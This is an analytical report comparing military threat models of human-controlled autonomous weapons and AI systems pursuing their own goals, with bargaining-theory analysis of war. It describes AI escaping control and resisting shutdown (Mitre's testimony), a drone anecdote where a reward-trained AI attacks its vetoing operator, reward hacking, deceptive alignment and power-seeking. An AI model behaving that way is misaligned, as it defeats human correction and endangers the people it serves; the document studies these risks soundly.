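# Human-controlled autonomous weapons and conflicts involving AI agency: two military threat models compared

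## What the two threat models are

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. The US Army's Patriot missile system and the US Navy's shipborne Close-In Weapon System, both fielded in the 1980s, have this ability. Each can detect an incoming missile and fire at it sooner than a crew could. Some armed forces now also use decision-support systems, software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans but leaves the order to attack to a person. The Pentagon is also building a network of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with software or machines to reach a goal.

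The two threat models describe different ways AI could lead to disaster. In the human-operator model, military AI serves human operators, and the danger comes from the operators' aims, errors or weak supervision. For example, a general orders a massacre and drones carry it out, or a tired lieutenant approves a bad target. In the AI-agency model, an artificial agent pursues goals that no human in command gave it, and conflict follows. *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, an October 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by former Pentagon officials Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, treats the debates over autonomous weapons and over the safety of the most advanced AI models as being about different problems. That seems right, but the debates share much of their vocabulary, and people often apply a worry or remedy from one to the other without noticing.

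A threat model is an account of who or what causes harm (the actor), with what aim (the goal), by what means, where a safeguard fails (the point of failure) and what would stop the harm (the remedy). In the entries below, misalignment means a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or operators intended. Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it.

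| Part | Human-operator model | AI-agency model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | A government, commander, operator or intruder who directs the system | One or more AI systems |
| Goal | The goal of the person in charge, lawful or criminal | A goal that nobody in command assigned |
| Means | Weapons, targeting software and networks under someone's authority | Whatever access the system has or can gain: networks, passwords, copies of itself, possibly weapons |
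| Point of failure | Criminal intent, human error, poor supervision, software faults, jamming, hacking | Misalignment that tests miss, then loss of control |
| Remedy | Law and punishment, training, testing, secure links, a person able to stop the attack | Better training of goals, tests for hidden goals, limits on access, a shutdown the system cannot block |

The last row matters most in practice. Nearly every remedy in the human-operator column depends on the machine obeying once a person reaches the controls, and in the AI-agency model it may not obey.

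### Autonomy and agency

In this report, autonomy means acting without further orders inside a delegated task, and agency means pursuing goals that nobody in command assigned. A Patriot battery in automatic mode has a lot of autonomy but no agency, because it picks which missile to shoot at, but people decided beforehand that it should shoot at missiles. A system could also have agency with almost no autonomy. For example, a planning assistant might only be able to write recommendations that an officer must sign, but training might have left it with a tendency to tilt them toward a goal of its own. A rule about autonomous weapons would not cover that assistant.

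Autonomy also comes in degrees. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes it as the amount of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), an essay from the US National Defense University, applies the term to individual functions. A drone may navigate by itself and still need permission to fire, so calling the whole drone "autonomous" conveys very little.

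The phrase "AI agent" can cause confusion here. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes agents as implementations in which AI tools are "empowered to take action on their own". Such a system is autonomous, but it normally works toward a goal that a person typed in. It would have agency, in the sense used here, only if it worked toward some other goal.

The two threat models also tend to concern different systems. Software that runs on a weapon has to be narrow and well bounded. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, it is unclear what large language models would add to autonomous weapons at present, and they would greatly increase the testing needed. If AI agency appears soon, it is more likely to be in a general-purpose model that runs in a data centre and is connected to the battlefield through planning and targeting software.

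### The American definitions and the "loop"

US policy on autonomous weapons dates from November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. This report uses the directive's 2023 successor, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can pick targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

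Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons differ only in how targets are selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and steer itself in. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks, so one human choice may cover many vehicles, but it cannot be every tank of a given model wherever one turns up. A homing missile that locks on after launch is a borderline case. It counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on.

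Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive's 2012 phrase "human operator" had become "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person. This definition matters for comparing the two models. If an AI agent selected a target and passed it to a drone, no operator in the directive's sense would have selected the target, so that selection would not qualify the drone as semi-autonomous.

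Public debate more often describes human control in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can watch and stop attacks, and a human out of the loop can do neither once the system is running. The directive's glossary calls an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop "operator-supervised", meaning that operators can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Semi-autonomous weapons roughly correspond to having a human in the loop, and autonomous weapons without an override correspond to having a human out of the loop.

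These phrases are also in official use. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, quotes a revised US targeting publication that describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and describes future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". That would be a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". However, a person's formal place in the loop is little indication of how good their judgement is. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubts, can lead people to approve that output reflexively.

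Decision-support systems fall outside all of these weapon categories. The Council on Foreign Relations article says staff use them to develop targets before anyone picks a weapon, and concludes that they are not weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues instead that the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system. The disagreement matters because an error in a target list can kill as many people as an error in a weapon's seeker head.

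The wording is under review and in dispute. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive over rewriting it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the public break between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in 2026 was partly over what "fully autonomous weapons" meant. UN negotiators in Geneva have so far agreed only on how to characterise such weapons.

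### "Artificial entities with agency"

Jim Mitre, a vice president of the American policy research organisation RAND, presented a version of the AI-agency model in the language of defence planning to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 March 2025. His written testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

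Mitre's five problems are these:

- Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give one side a decisive advantage, such as a first cyber strike that disables the enemy's means of retaliating in kind.
- Systemic shifts: AGI might change the balance of power more gradually, by favouring, say, mass over precision or those who hide over those who seek.
- Empowered nonexperts: AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to amateurs how to make dangerous weapons.
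- Artificial entities: AGI might have enough autonomy and agency to count as "an independent actor on the global stage".
- Instability: the race for AGI might itself cause a war, because governments could act on what they believe a rival is about to gain.

Only the artificial-entities problem belongs to the AI-agency model. In the other four problems, people or states do the harm, and they use AGI or compete for it. The instability problem is close to what theorists of war call a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. A state that expects its rival to grow much stronger has little reason to rely on the rival's promises, whether or not an AI has aims of its own.

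To illustrate the threat from an artificial entity, Mitre asks the senators to consider an AGI with advanced programming skills that can "break out of the box" and act across cyberspace beyond human control. It might be misaligned and do harm that nobody intended. In the extreme case, its objectives would give it an incentive to resist being turned off. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of remarks by Mitre, uses the label "artificial entities with agency" and records his warning that progress on one of the five problems may undermine progress on the others. For example, a government that hurries to get a wonder weapon before its rival has less time to find out what goals its own system has learned.

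Mitre's testimony is thin evidence for the loss-of-control scenario and was not meant as a forecast. In about three pages, he calls AGI plausible but gives no probability, and he supports the scenario by citing earlier Senate testimony by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The testimony is useful because it makes the scenario something staff can plan for, and in the spoken version Mitre advised the government to prepare for a loss of control in advance. The entity he describes has no guns and acts through computer networks, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover autonomous cyberspace capabilities. A separate RAND paper discusses AGI in robotic bodies, which would make the two threat models physically more similar.

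### One destroyed convoy, five causes

Suppose an army sends a swarm of thirty armed drones to stop enemy supply trucks on a mountain road. A commander sets the area and the hours, and an operator activates the swarm. The drones select targets within those limits and destroy a convoy of civilian buses.

Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an attack. The wreckage shows whose drones hit the buses, but it is much harder to establish what made them strike, because the burnt road looks the same in every version of the scenario. Suppose also that the army keeps the kind of archive that Annett and Giordano recommend, a continuous record of system functions, decision sequences and operator inputs.

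The commander may have wanted the buses destroyed. If so, no machine malfunctioned, and the attack is a plain example of the human-operator model. The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. An attack carried out on a criminal order is therefore an intended engagement, and rules written to prevent weapon failures do not cover it. Better drones would only make such an attack more reliable. Investigators would find evidence of the commander's intent in the mission file, the target list and the commander's messages. The remedies are prosecution and a duty to refuse unlawful orders.

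The image classifier may instead have mistaken buses for military trucks. The human-operator model also covers this error, as a failure of testing and supervision. Automated weapons have made lethal identification errors before. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, reports that Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, killing three allied service members. Investigators would look for the stored images, the label and confidence score the software gave each vehicle, and whatever the operator saw. They could then run the same images through the software again. With a neural network, this may show that the error occurs but not why, since engineers cannot trace the network's behaviour through explicit rules as they can with conventional code. A smaller strike area and tests on realistic terrain would help. A human check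 helps only if the person has time and some independent source of information; otherwise, automation bias may lead them to accept the software's mistake.

If someone hijacked the control link, the drones' memory would hold commands that the control station never sent. The hijacker is still a person with a purpose, though not the person the army expected to be in control, so the case stays in the human-operator model. The remedies are to authenticate commands, protect against tampering, and have drones abort when they lose a trusted signal. Two variants are closer to the border between the two models. The intruder could itself be an AI agent working toward a goal nobody gave it, in which case the drones suffered a human-operator failure and the attacker belongs to the AI-agency model. Or the intruder could have corrupted the drones' model months earlier, through the supply chain. CNAS observes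 that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, so the army would need records of who had access to the model and its training data to tell sabotage from a training accident.

Unforeseen interaction between systems fits neither model well. Suppose one drone reports a possible truck with low confidence. Nearby drones pass the report on, each drone counts the repeats as separate sightings, and the shared confidence rises above the threshold for attack. Every component has met its specification, nobody gave a bad order, and no machine has acquired a goal. The human-operator model can treat this as weak supervision, but it is hard to identify who should have foreseen the failure. To find the cause, investigators would need synchronized logs from the whole swarm, and perhaps the enemy's records too if decoys or jammers played a part. Punishing the operator or retraining one classifier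 would not help. Testing the systems together would, as would limiting how many strikes the swarm can make before a person reviews the situation. The Department of Defense requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" in testing, but tests cannot cover every combination of systems and conditions.

The remaining cause is a goal the AI acquired. CNAS describes how this can happen without an intruder. Researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The agent learned to go right, and it still did so when they moved the coin. A swarm trained on ranges where every vehicle was hostile might similarly learn to stop traffic instead of enemy supplies. This is misalignment, but I would hesitate to call it the full AI-agency model. It falls between the two models because the swarm hides nothing and an operator can still switch it off. In the full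 model, a coordinating system would strike the buses to serve some end beyond the mission and work around the people who might stop it.

A wrong goal and a wrong label can be hard to tell apart in the log of a single attack. To distinguish them, testers would have to present the swarm with buses that it correctly identifies. If it attacks them, its goal is wrong, and if it holds fire, the fault was in recognition. However, a system with a wrong goal might hold fire because it recognised the test. The training history, including what the developers rewarded, is also relevant evidence, as is any reasoning the system wrote out, unless training has taught it to omit the incriminating parts. The diagnosis matters because the remedies conflict. Better recognition corrects a classification error, but CNAS warns that more capability may only make a system that has learned to attack the wrong things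 better at finding them. The army would have to withdraw and retrain such a system, restrict what it can reach, and keep a means of shutdown outside its control.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

An anecdote made public in 2023 combined the two threat models. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, chief of AI test and operations at the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London on 23 and 24 May. The society's published highlights, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2023), described a simulated test in which a drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites and a human gave the final go or no-go. In this account, the AI had been rewarded in training for destroying the sites, so it treated a no-go as interference and attacked the operator.

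The story spread as news of a real test. The Irish Times' *AI controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) quoted Hamilton's explanation that the drone "got its points by killing that threat", and the trade outlet Defence Connect ran the story as *Skynet goes rogue*. On 2 June the society added a correction to its website, saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military (quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*). A news report of 3 June, carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023), traced the confusion to the society's blog post. Hamilton did not withdraw the idea. In the fuller statement printed in Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't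 Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, he said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

The set-up in the anecdote comes from the human-operator model: the drone has an assigned mission, and a person approves each strike. The failure is a borderline case of the AI-agency model, since the drone keeps its assigned goal but treats its commander as an obstacle. The story is not a reason to put a human in the loop, because there already was one, and that person's veto set off the attack. It is an argument about reward design and, with no test behind it, gives no evidence of how drones behave. A simulator would reward this behaviour if it gave points for destroyed missile sites and none for obeying a refusal, and let the drone fire at its own operator.

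## Why weapons that obey their operators could still make war more likely or worse

A weapon can do what its commander orders and still make war more likely, because governments deciding whether to fight consider what their weapons can do and the money and lives they could lose by using them. The human-operator model therefore includes arguments about these losses, speed, obedience and responsibility, as well as malfunctions and war crimes.

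### Cheaper war

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to. His bargaining model is also a good way to test the claim that autonomous weapons make governments too willing to fight by reducing their losses.

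Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory, and let x be A's share of it, from 0 to 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A wins with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the territory. A's expected payoff from war is p − a, so A accepts no share below that. B's expected payoff from war is 1 − p − b. A settlement leaves B with 1 − x, which B prefers to war as long as x is below p + b. Any share between p − a and p + b is therefore better for both sides than a war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war.

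As long as the two sides agree on p, cheaper war narrows the range without closing it. Disagreement can close it. If B puts A's chance of winning at q instead of p, A still insists on p − a, but B now concedes no more than q + b. A deal exists only if p − q, the size of the disagreement, is no greater than a + b. (This simple version assumes that the territory is easy to divide and that neither government likes gambling for its own sake.)

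Suppose A and B are dividing a disputed good, and A puts its own chance of winning a war over it at 0.7 while B puts A's chance at 0.5. If war would bring each side losses equal to 0.15 of the good's value, A will accept a share of at least 0.55 and B will concede up to 0.65, so they can settle anywhere in between. If autonomous weapons cut each side's losses to 0.05, A will accept no less than 0.65 and B will concede no more than 0.55. No division then satisfies both, even though neither side has become greedier or changed its mind about who would win. If only A's losses fall, 0.65 is the only share both will accept, and peace depends on their finding it.

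The example assumes that the two sides disagree, but Fearon thought the disagreement needed explaining. Rational governments know that their estimates can't both be right, and both could gain by comparing what they know, but each side has secrets and a reason to lie about them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan couldn't explain its war plan without spoiling it.

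Autonomous weapons probably make this problem worse. Satellite images can show how many tanks a country has, but not how well its targeting software copes with jamming, and a government that demonstrated this would help its rival prepare. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) adds that policymakers who are unsure what AI weapons can do may overrate them for fear of investing too little, and may even seek a conflict to test them. If so, states disagree more about their relative strength while losing less by fighting.

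It is unclear how far autonomous weapons would lower the cost of war, which in Fearon's model includes everything a state loses by fighting, relative to what it could gain. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) concentrate on soldiers' lives. They argue that governments are restrained by the political consequences of soldiers' deaths, and that replacing soldiers with machines removes this restraint. They expect equally matched states to have more small clashes, any of which could grow into a wider war. They also expect less protest at home when a strong state attacks a weak one. Better engineering would not help, because more capable machines replace more soldiers. Their argument holds even if the machines kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, because more frequent wars could still cause more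 deaths overall. They want armies to keep a substantial human presence on the battlefield, so that going to war still puts soldiers' lives at risk.

This position paper does not measure how strongly casualties restrain governments. Soldiers' deaths are also only part of what a state loses in a war. Bombed cities, lost trade and the risk of nuclear retaliation remain even if machines replace soldiers, so a fall from 0.15 to 0.05 would be extreme for two nuclear powers. Such a fall is more plausible for a rich state attacking an enemy that cannot reach its territory. In that case, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the weaker side to turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians. That would increase the attacker's losses again, but perhaps only after the war had begun.

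The argument also depends on whether leaders themselves suffer from the wars they start. Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker and sets aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although he considers such cases very important in practice. A soldier's death restrains a leader only if voters, families or fellow officers can make the leader suffer for it. Such deaths do little to restrain a dictator who can ignore these groups. Removing soldiers should therefore change the behaviour of democracies more than that of dictatorships, where most people look for the danger.

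Replacing troops with cheaper machines may also make threats less convincing. Fearon lists mobilising troops and supporting troops abroad among the ways to make a threat believable, and a bluffing government would hesitate to pay for either. A government loses less if a garrison of machines is destroyed, so sending one should give a rival weaker evidence that the government is willing to fight.

### When lower costs deter

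Lower costs can also prevent wars, because they make a defender more willing to fight. Another version of Fearon's model shows both effects. A and B agree on A's chance of winning, p, but A does not know B's cost of war. A makes one demand, and B either gives in or fights. B fights if its cost is less than the demand minus p. A larger demand gains A more if B gives in, but it also makes war more likely.

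Suppose p is 0.5, A already holds half of the territory, and A thinks B's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a maximum M. A's best demand then exceeds p by (M − a)/2, or equals p if a is larger than M. The chance of war is that excess divided by M. The values below are invented, and each case assumes that autonomous weapons cut their owner's costs to a third of what they were.

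| Who has the weapons | A's cost | B's possible cost | A's best demand | Chance of war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.575 | 25% |
| A only | 0.05 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.625 | about 42% |
| B only | 0.15 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.5 (no change) | 0 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.525 | 25% |

If only the challenger has the weapons, war becomes much more likely. If only the defender has them, the challenger does best to make no demands. If both sides have them, the challenger demands less, but the risk of war is the same as when neither has them. In this version of the model, the danger comes from the costs of war falling more for one side than for the other. However, the model lets only the challenger make demands. In reality, weapons that help a defender resist demands now might encourage it to make its own later.

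Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede a narrower case for deterrence. They accept that other states might have to build autonomous forces if an aggressive power built some that nobody could counter with conventional forces, human-controlled machines or nuclear threats, but they regard this scenario as hypothetical.

These calculations cannot explain why a particular war broke out. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If a state with a drone army attacks its neighbour, nobody will be able to show that it would have held back had its own soldiers been at risk. Evidence that states fight more when they expect to lose fewer soldiers would have to come from how often they fight across many disputes.

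### Speed

Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats, and both have authorised their systems to return fire. One side fires a warning shot. The other side's software classifies it as an attack and shoots back. The first side's sensors detect the incoming fire, and its shore battery starts firing too. Every system has followed its orders, but boats have been sunk before an admiral hears about the warning shot. The admiral must now decide how to respond to the loss of a patrol, which is harder than deciding how to respond to one shot. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues describe the first step of such a sequence, in which a system guarding a border misreads warning shots and returns fire or recommends doing so. They also describe an operator who cannot override a faulty engagement in time.

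Speed produces this result only if both sides have delegated the decision to fire, each response is strong enough to trigger another, and nobody can halt both forces. If each response is one and a half times as large as the last, the tenth is about 58 times as large as the original shot, whereas if each is four fifths as large, the tenth is about a tenth of the original. Speed determines how many responses take place before someone intervenes. At five seconds each, ten take less than a minute. A navy could therefore reduce the danger without slowing its defences by programming its boats to answer with less force than they received, or to answer once and withdraw.

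People often compare this danger to a flash crash, a sudden market collapse in which automated traders react to one another. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5 or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The comparison supports the basic worry, since many programs that each followed sensible rules produced a result that no one wanted. It is limited, though, because an exchange can halt all its traders at once. In 2010 a five-second automatic pause in futures trading helped to end the fall, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two hostile navies have no shared body that could pause their weapons, and the loss of a ship can't be reversed.

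In other respects the market comparison exaggerates the danger. A trading program can send thousands of orders at almost no cost, but a boat runs out of missiles, and reinforcements take hours or days to arrive. Such delays in physical combat give leaders a chance to step in. Attacks on computer networks have fewer delays, so the comparison fits them better.

Speed can also affect decisions before anyone fires, by raising the value of striking first. Suppose A wins with probability f if it attacks first and s if B does, and war costs them a and b respectively. A will keep a deal only if its share of what is in dispute is at least f − a, and B will keep it only if A's share is no more than s + b. With f at 0.6, s at 0.4 and costs of 0.15 each, any share for A from 0.45 to 0.55 is stable. If the costs fall to 0.05 each, A needs at least 0.55 but B allows at most 0.45. No deal can then keep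 the peace, even if both sides know everything about each other, because at least one would gain by breaking it. Powell (2006) treats this commitment problem as one of several in which a large, rapid shift in power makes bargaining fail, a logic that some writers also apply to shifts between humans and AI.

Whether autonomous weapons favour the attacker is unclear. A swarm that could destroy an air force on the ground would favour striking first. Thousands of cheap drones hidden in barns would discourage it, since they could survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate. An advantage to the defender widens the range of stable deals. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages cause wars by themselves, and thought it more plausible that they make other disputes harder to settle. Even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in attacking early did not conclude that every settlement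 was hopeless, and they had previously lived in peace with the same weapons.

An autonomous weapon may also be less likely than a soldier to fire too soon. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot because he could be killed if he waits. A robot has no life to protect, so its commanders can order it to wait until an approaching driver's intentions are clear, and they have less reason to retaliate after losing a robot than after losing a soldier. If the robot also identifies targets more accurately than tired people do, civilians are safer and war is less likely. But accuracy in trials may not carry over to war. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn that systems can fail when conditions differ from those in their training data, as when a model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Unlike frightened soldiers, who make mistakes one at a time, a thousand weapons running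 the same software can all make the same mistake at once.

### Forces that never refuse

A ruler who wants to seize power illegally needs other people's help. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, officers may warn parliament, and a driver may tell his brother. If a coup needs fifty officers, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 8%. If the same plan needs three people and a machine force, the chance is about 86%. Real officers do not decide independently, since one refusal can encourage others and visible success can win over the undecided, but a smaller conspiracy is still less likely to be exposed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that machines that replace soldiers threaten representative government without safeguards against their use by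 a tyrant.

This argument assumes that the weapons work perfectly. It also requires several conditions that present forces do not obviously meet. The plotters must control the codes and networks that direct the machines. The machines must be strong enough to defeat or intimidate the rest of the armed forces, and must keep running without mechanics, fuel crews and network engineers, who could refuse to work. Running a country without the cooperation of its civil servants is also harder than destroying a presidential guard. If an army buys robots but keeps many people in technical and support jobs, the check on its rulers is weaker but still exists.

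States have strong reasons to keep command of such weapons. A government that fears its generals can prevent any one of them from activating a large force alone by requiring several offices to agree. Obedience can even protect a lawful government, since machines do not mutiny and officers cannot persuade them to join a coup. These safeguards work mainly against plotters below the head of government. They do much less against a head of government who is plotting and who appoints the heads of those offices.

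One possible answer is to build machines that refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide. But a system that can refuse a criminal president has to judge which orders are lawful, and if it judges wrongly it can also refuse a legitimate president. Designers can limit this danger by allowing the system only to withhold force and call for human review. Even then, a machine that can refuse its operators conflicts with what people worried about AI agency want, which is a machine that humans can always correct.

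A coup that people start with AI could also end with the AI in power. A contributor to the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that people attempting a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. That seems right for a coup run by capable general-purpose systems, but it matters less for one that relies on simple armed drones, which cannot run a government.

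### Blame and witnesses

The threat of punishment restrains a commander only if someone can be blamed afterwards. Blame usually requires that a person knew what was likely to happen and could have prevented it. With autonomous weapons, one person may have the knowledge and another the control. An engineer may know that the software confuses ambulances with troop carriers but have no say in where the army uses it. The commander who chooses the place may never have heard of the fault. The operator may see a recommendation and a button, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that "human-in-the-loop" increasingly means pressing that button with little insight into what the weapon is doing or why. If everyone in the chain can honestly say that someone else had the decisive knowledge or made the decisive choice, each has less reason to be careful.

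There may also be fewer witnesses. Soldiers have exposed massacres that their commanders wanted to hide, and replacing soldiers with robots removes that check. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect that fewer people would know about covert campaigns, and that both leaders and the public could get a false picture of how the weapons perform. They propose detailed public reports on what the weapons do, with access for journalists and independent observers. In the bargaining model, a government has less reason to avoid a war that its voters cannot see. Similarly, a state may risk a raid that it would never openly order if it can blame a software fault. But the same excuse can also help end a crisis, because two governments that want to avoid war may both find it convenient to call a real attack an accident.

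How diffuse responsibility becomes depends partly on the law. A parliament could make the commander who activates a weapon answerable for checking its known limits, or require the state to compensate victims even if no one was at fault. A weapon's logs can also be better evidence than a soldier's memory, which fades and changes, but only if the army keeps the logs and lets outsiders see them. An army with something to hide has a strong incentive not to. Existing armies also punish their own soldiers unevenly, so autonomous weapons should be judged against that record rather than against an ideal court.

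### Spread to armed groups

These arguments become harder to rebut if the weapons spread beyond governments. If a state loses control of a raid, its enemy can threaten its cities and trade, but an insurgent group may have neither and may be unable to promise that all its members will keep a ceasefire. Autonomous weapons could let such a group attack without training many pilots or risking many fighters, and if the weapons were built from commercial parts, the victim might struggle to tell from the wreckage who had attacked.

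Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that wide proliferation is unavoidable because much of the necessary software is publicly available and the hardware is modest. Their example is the V-Bat, a drone from the American company Shield AI that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its onboard computer performs about 100 trillion operations per second, far below the 4,800 trillion they cite as the 2023 US export threshold for advanced chips. They conclude that restricting chips would do little, and that guarding trained military models and their training data is more feasible. However, most of their evidence concerns states and companies. They acknowledge that combining the parts into a working weapon takes substantial engineering, which a national arms industry can manage more easily than a militia.

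Armed groups have some of the same reasons as governments to want control of their weapons. A leader who depends on local support does not want a drone to attack a wedding by mistake, and a group short of money does not want to waste its few weapons on decoys. Many groups can already get cheap remote-controlled drones, so autonomy would not give them their first means of attacking from the air. Its main benefits would be that jamming the control link would no longer stop an attack and that a group could fly more drones than it has pilots. A group with six trained pilots could launch sixty drones at once if it could buy, arm and maintain them.

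## Why artificial agents with their own goals might fight humans or each other

Unlike the dangers described so far, the AI-agency model depends on the claims that a machine could acquire its own goal and that pursuing this goal would bring it into conflict with people. The usual case for both claims is the power-seeking argument, which predates current AI methods. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) restated this argument for systems like GPT-4. The paper assumes that developers first train a large neural network on text and other data, then reward it for behaviour that human raters prefer.

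In this section, a system has a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes. A system can have a goal without being conscious or hating anyone.

### The power-seeking argument

In numbered form, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers will build AI systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of real-world tasks.
2. These systems will plan toward goals, and some of the goals will be broad, meaning that they apply over long periods, on a large scale or in situations unlike anything in training.
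3. Some of the broad goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Almost any broad goal is easier to achieve if the system has more resources and influence, and if nobody switches it off or changes its goal.
5. A system that understands its situation will behave well for as long as people can correct it, so training and testing will not reliably remove its unwanted goals.
6. After deployment, some of these systems will be able to gain so much power that people can no longer correct them.

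Premise 3 follows from the way developers train such systems. They reward behaviour rather than writing a goal into the network, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. In one experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, human raters rewarded a system for grabbing a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing. Whenever raters make mistakes, a system that learns to convince them will earn more reward than one that learns to do the task. Many real tasks require resources, so training could also teach a system to gather resources for their own sake. This happened on a small scale with a system that needed keys to open boxes. Keys were scarce in training, and when they later became plentiful, the system kept collecting more than it could use.

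The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up premise 4 as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A mathematical version defines the power of a position as its average value across a wide range of possible goals. Suppose one road leads to a single town and another leads to a junction with roads to three more. A traveller whose destination is chosen at random from the four towns will take the second road three times out of four. A theorem generalises this example, showing that for most goals, the best plan tends to pass through positions that keep many options open. But training does not choose goals at random, so the theorem does not establish how often trained systems will seek power.

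Premise 5 is the least intuitive. Two systems could have the same unwanted goal, but one could be short-sighted and the other far-sighted. The short-sighted system would act on its goal at once and get a low reward, so training would change it. The far-sighted system would do what the trainers reward, because this makes them more likely to deploy it and less likely to alter its goal. Training would then leave that goal unchanged. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and it requires the system to tell training from real use. In an early test of a related ability, they found that GPT-4 could identify which news articles were too recent to have been in its initial training data.

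Premise 2 matters most because premises 4 and 5 depend on it. A robot whose only goal is to fetch one cup of coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown for a few minutes, but it has no use for an army and nothing to gain from months of good behaviour. The evidence that systems acquire broad goals is rather limited. Ngo and colleagues point out that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. Its goal, or something like one, extended beyond its training. But that goal was obedience, so the example supports premise 2 while giving some hope about premise 3.

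A better reason to expect broad goals is that customers will want them. Companies would like systems that can do months of research or run a large organisation, and developers may train systems directly on such tasks. Military staffs would have similar uses for them. An AI planner assigned to keep an army supplied through the winter would have reasons to hoard fuel, keep its access to the transport network, and avoid being shut down before spring. Because a commander gave it the task, this would be a borderline case between the two threat models, like the imaginary drone that attacked its own operator.

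### An AI as a party to a war

A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* objects that a system that seeks power need not start a war, and expects AIs to compromise with humans because war is usually costly.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein takes the objection seriously and asks when such deals would fail. Totschnig's *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had earlier criticized writers on AI risk for neglecting the possibility that an AI would see humans as a threat to its existence and attack them deliberately.

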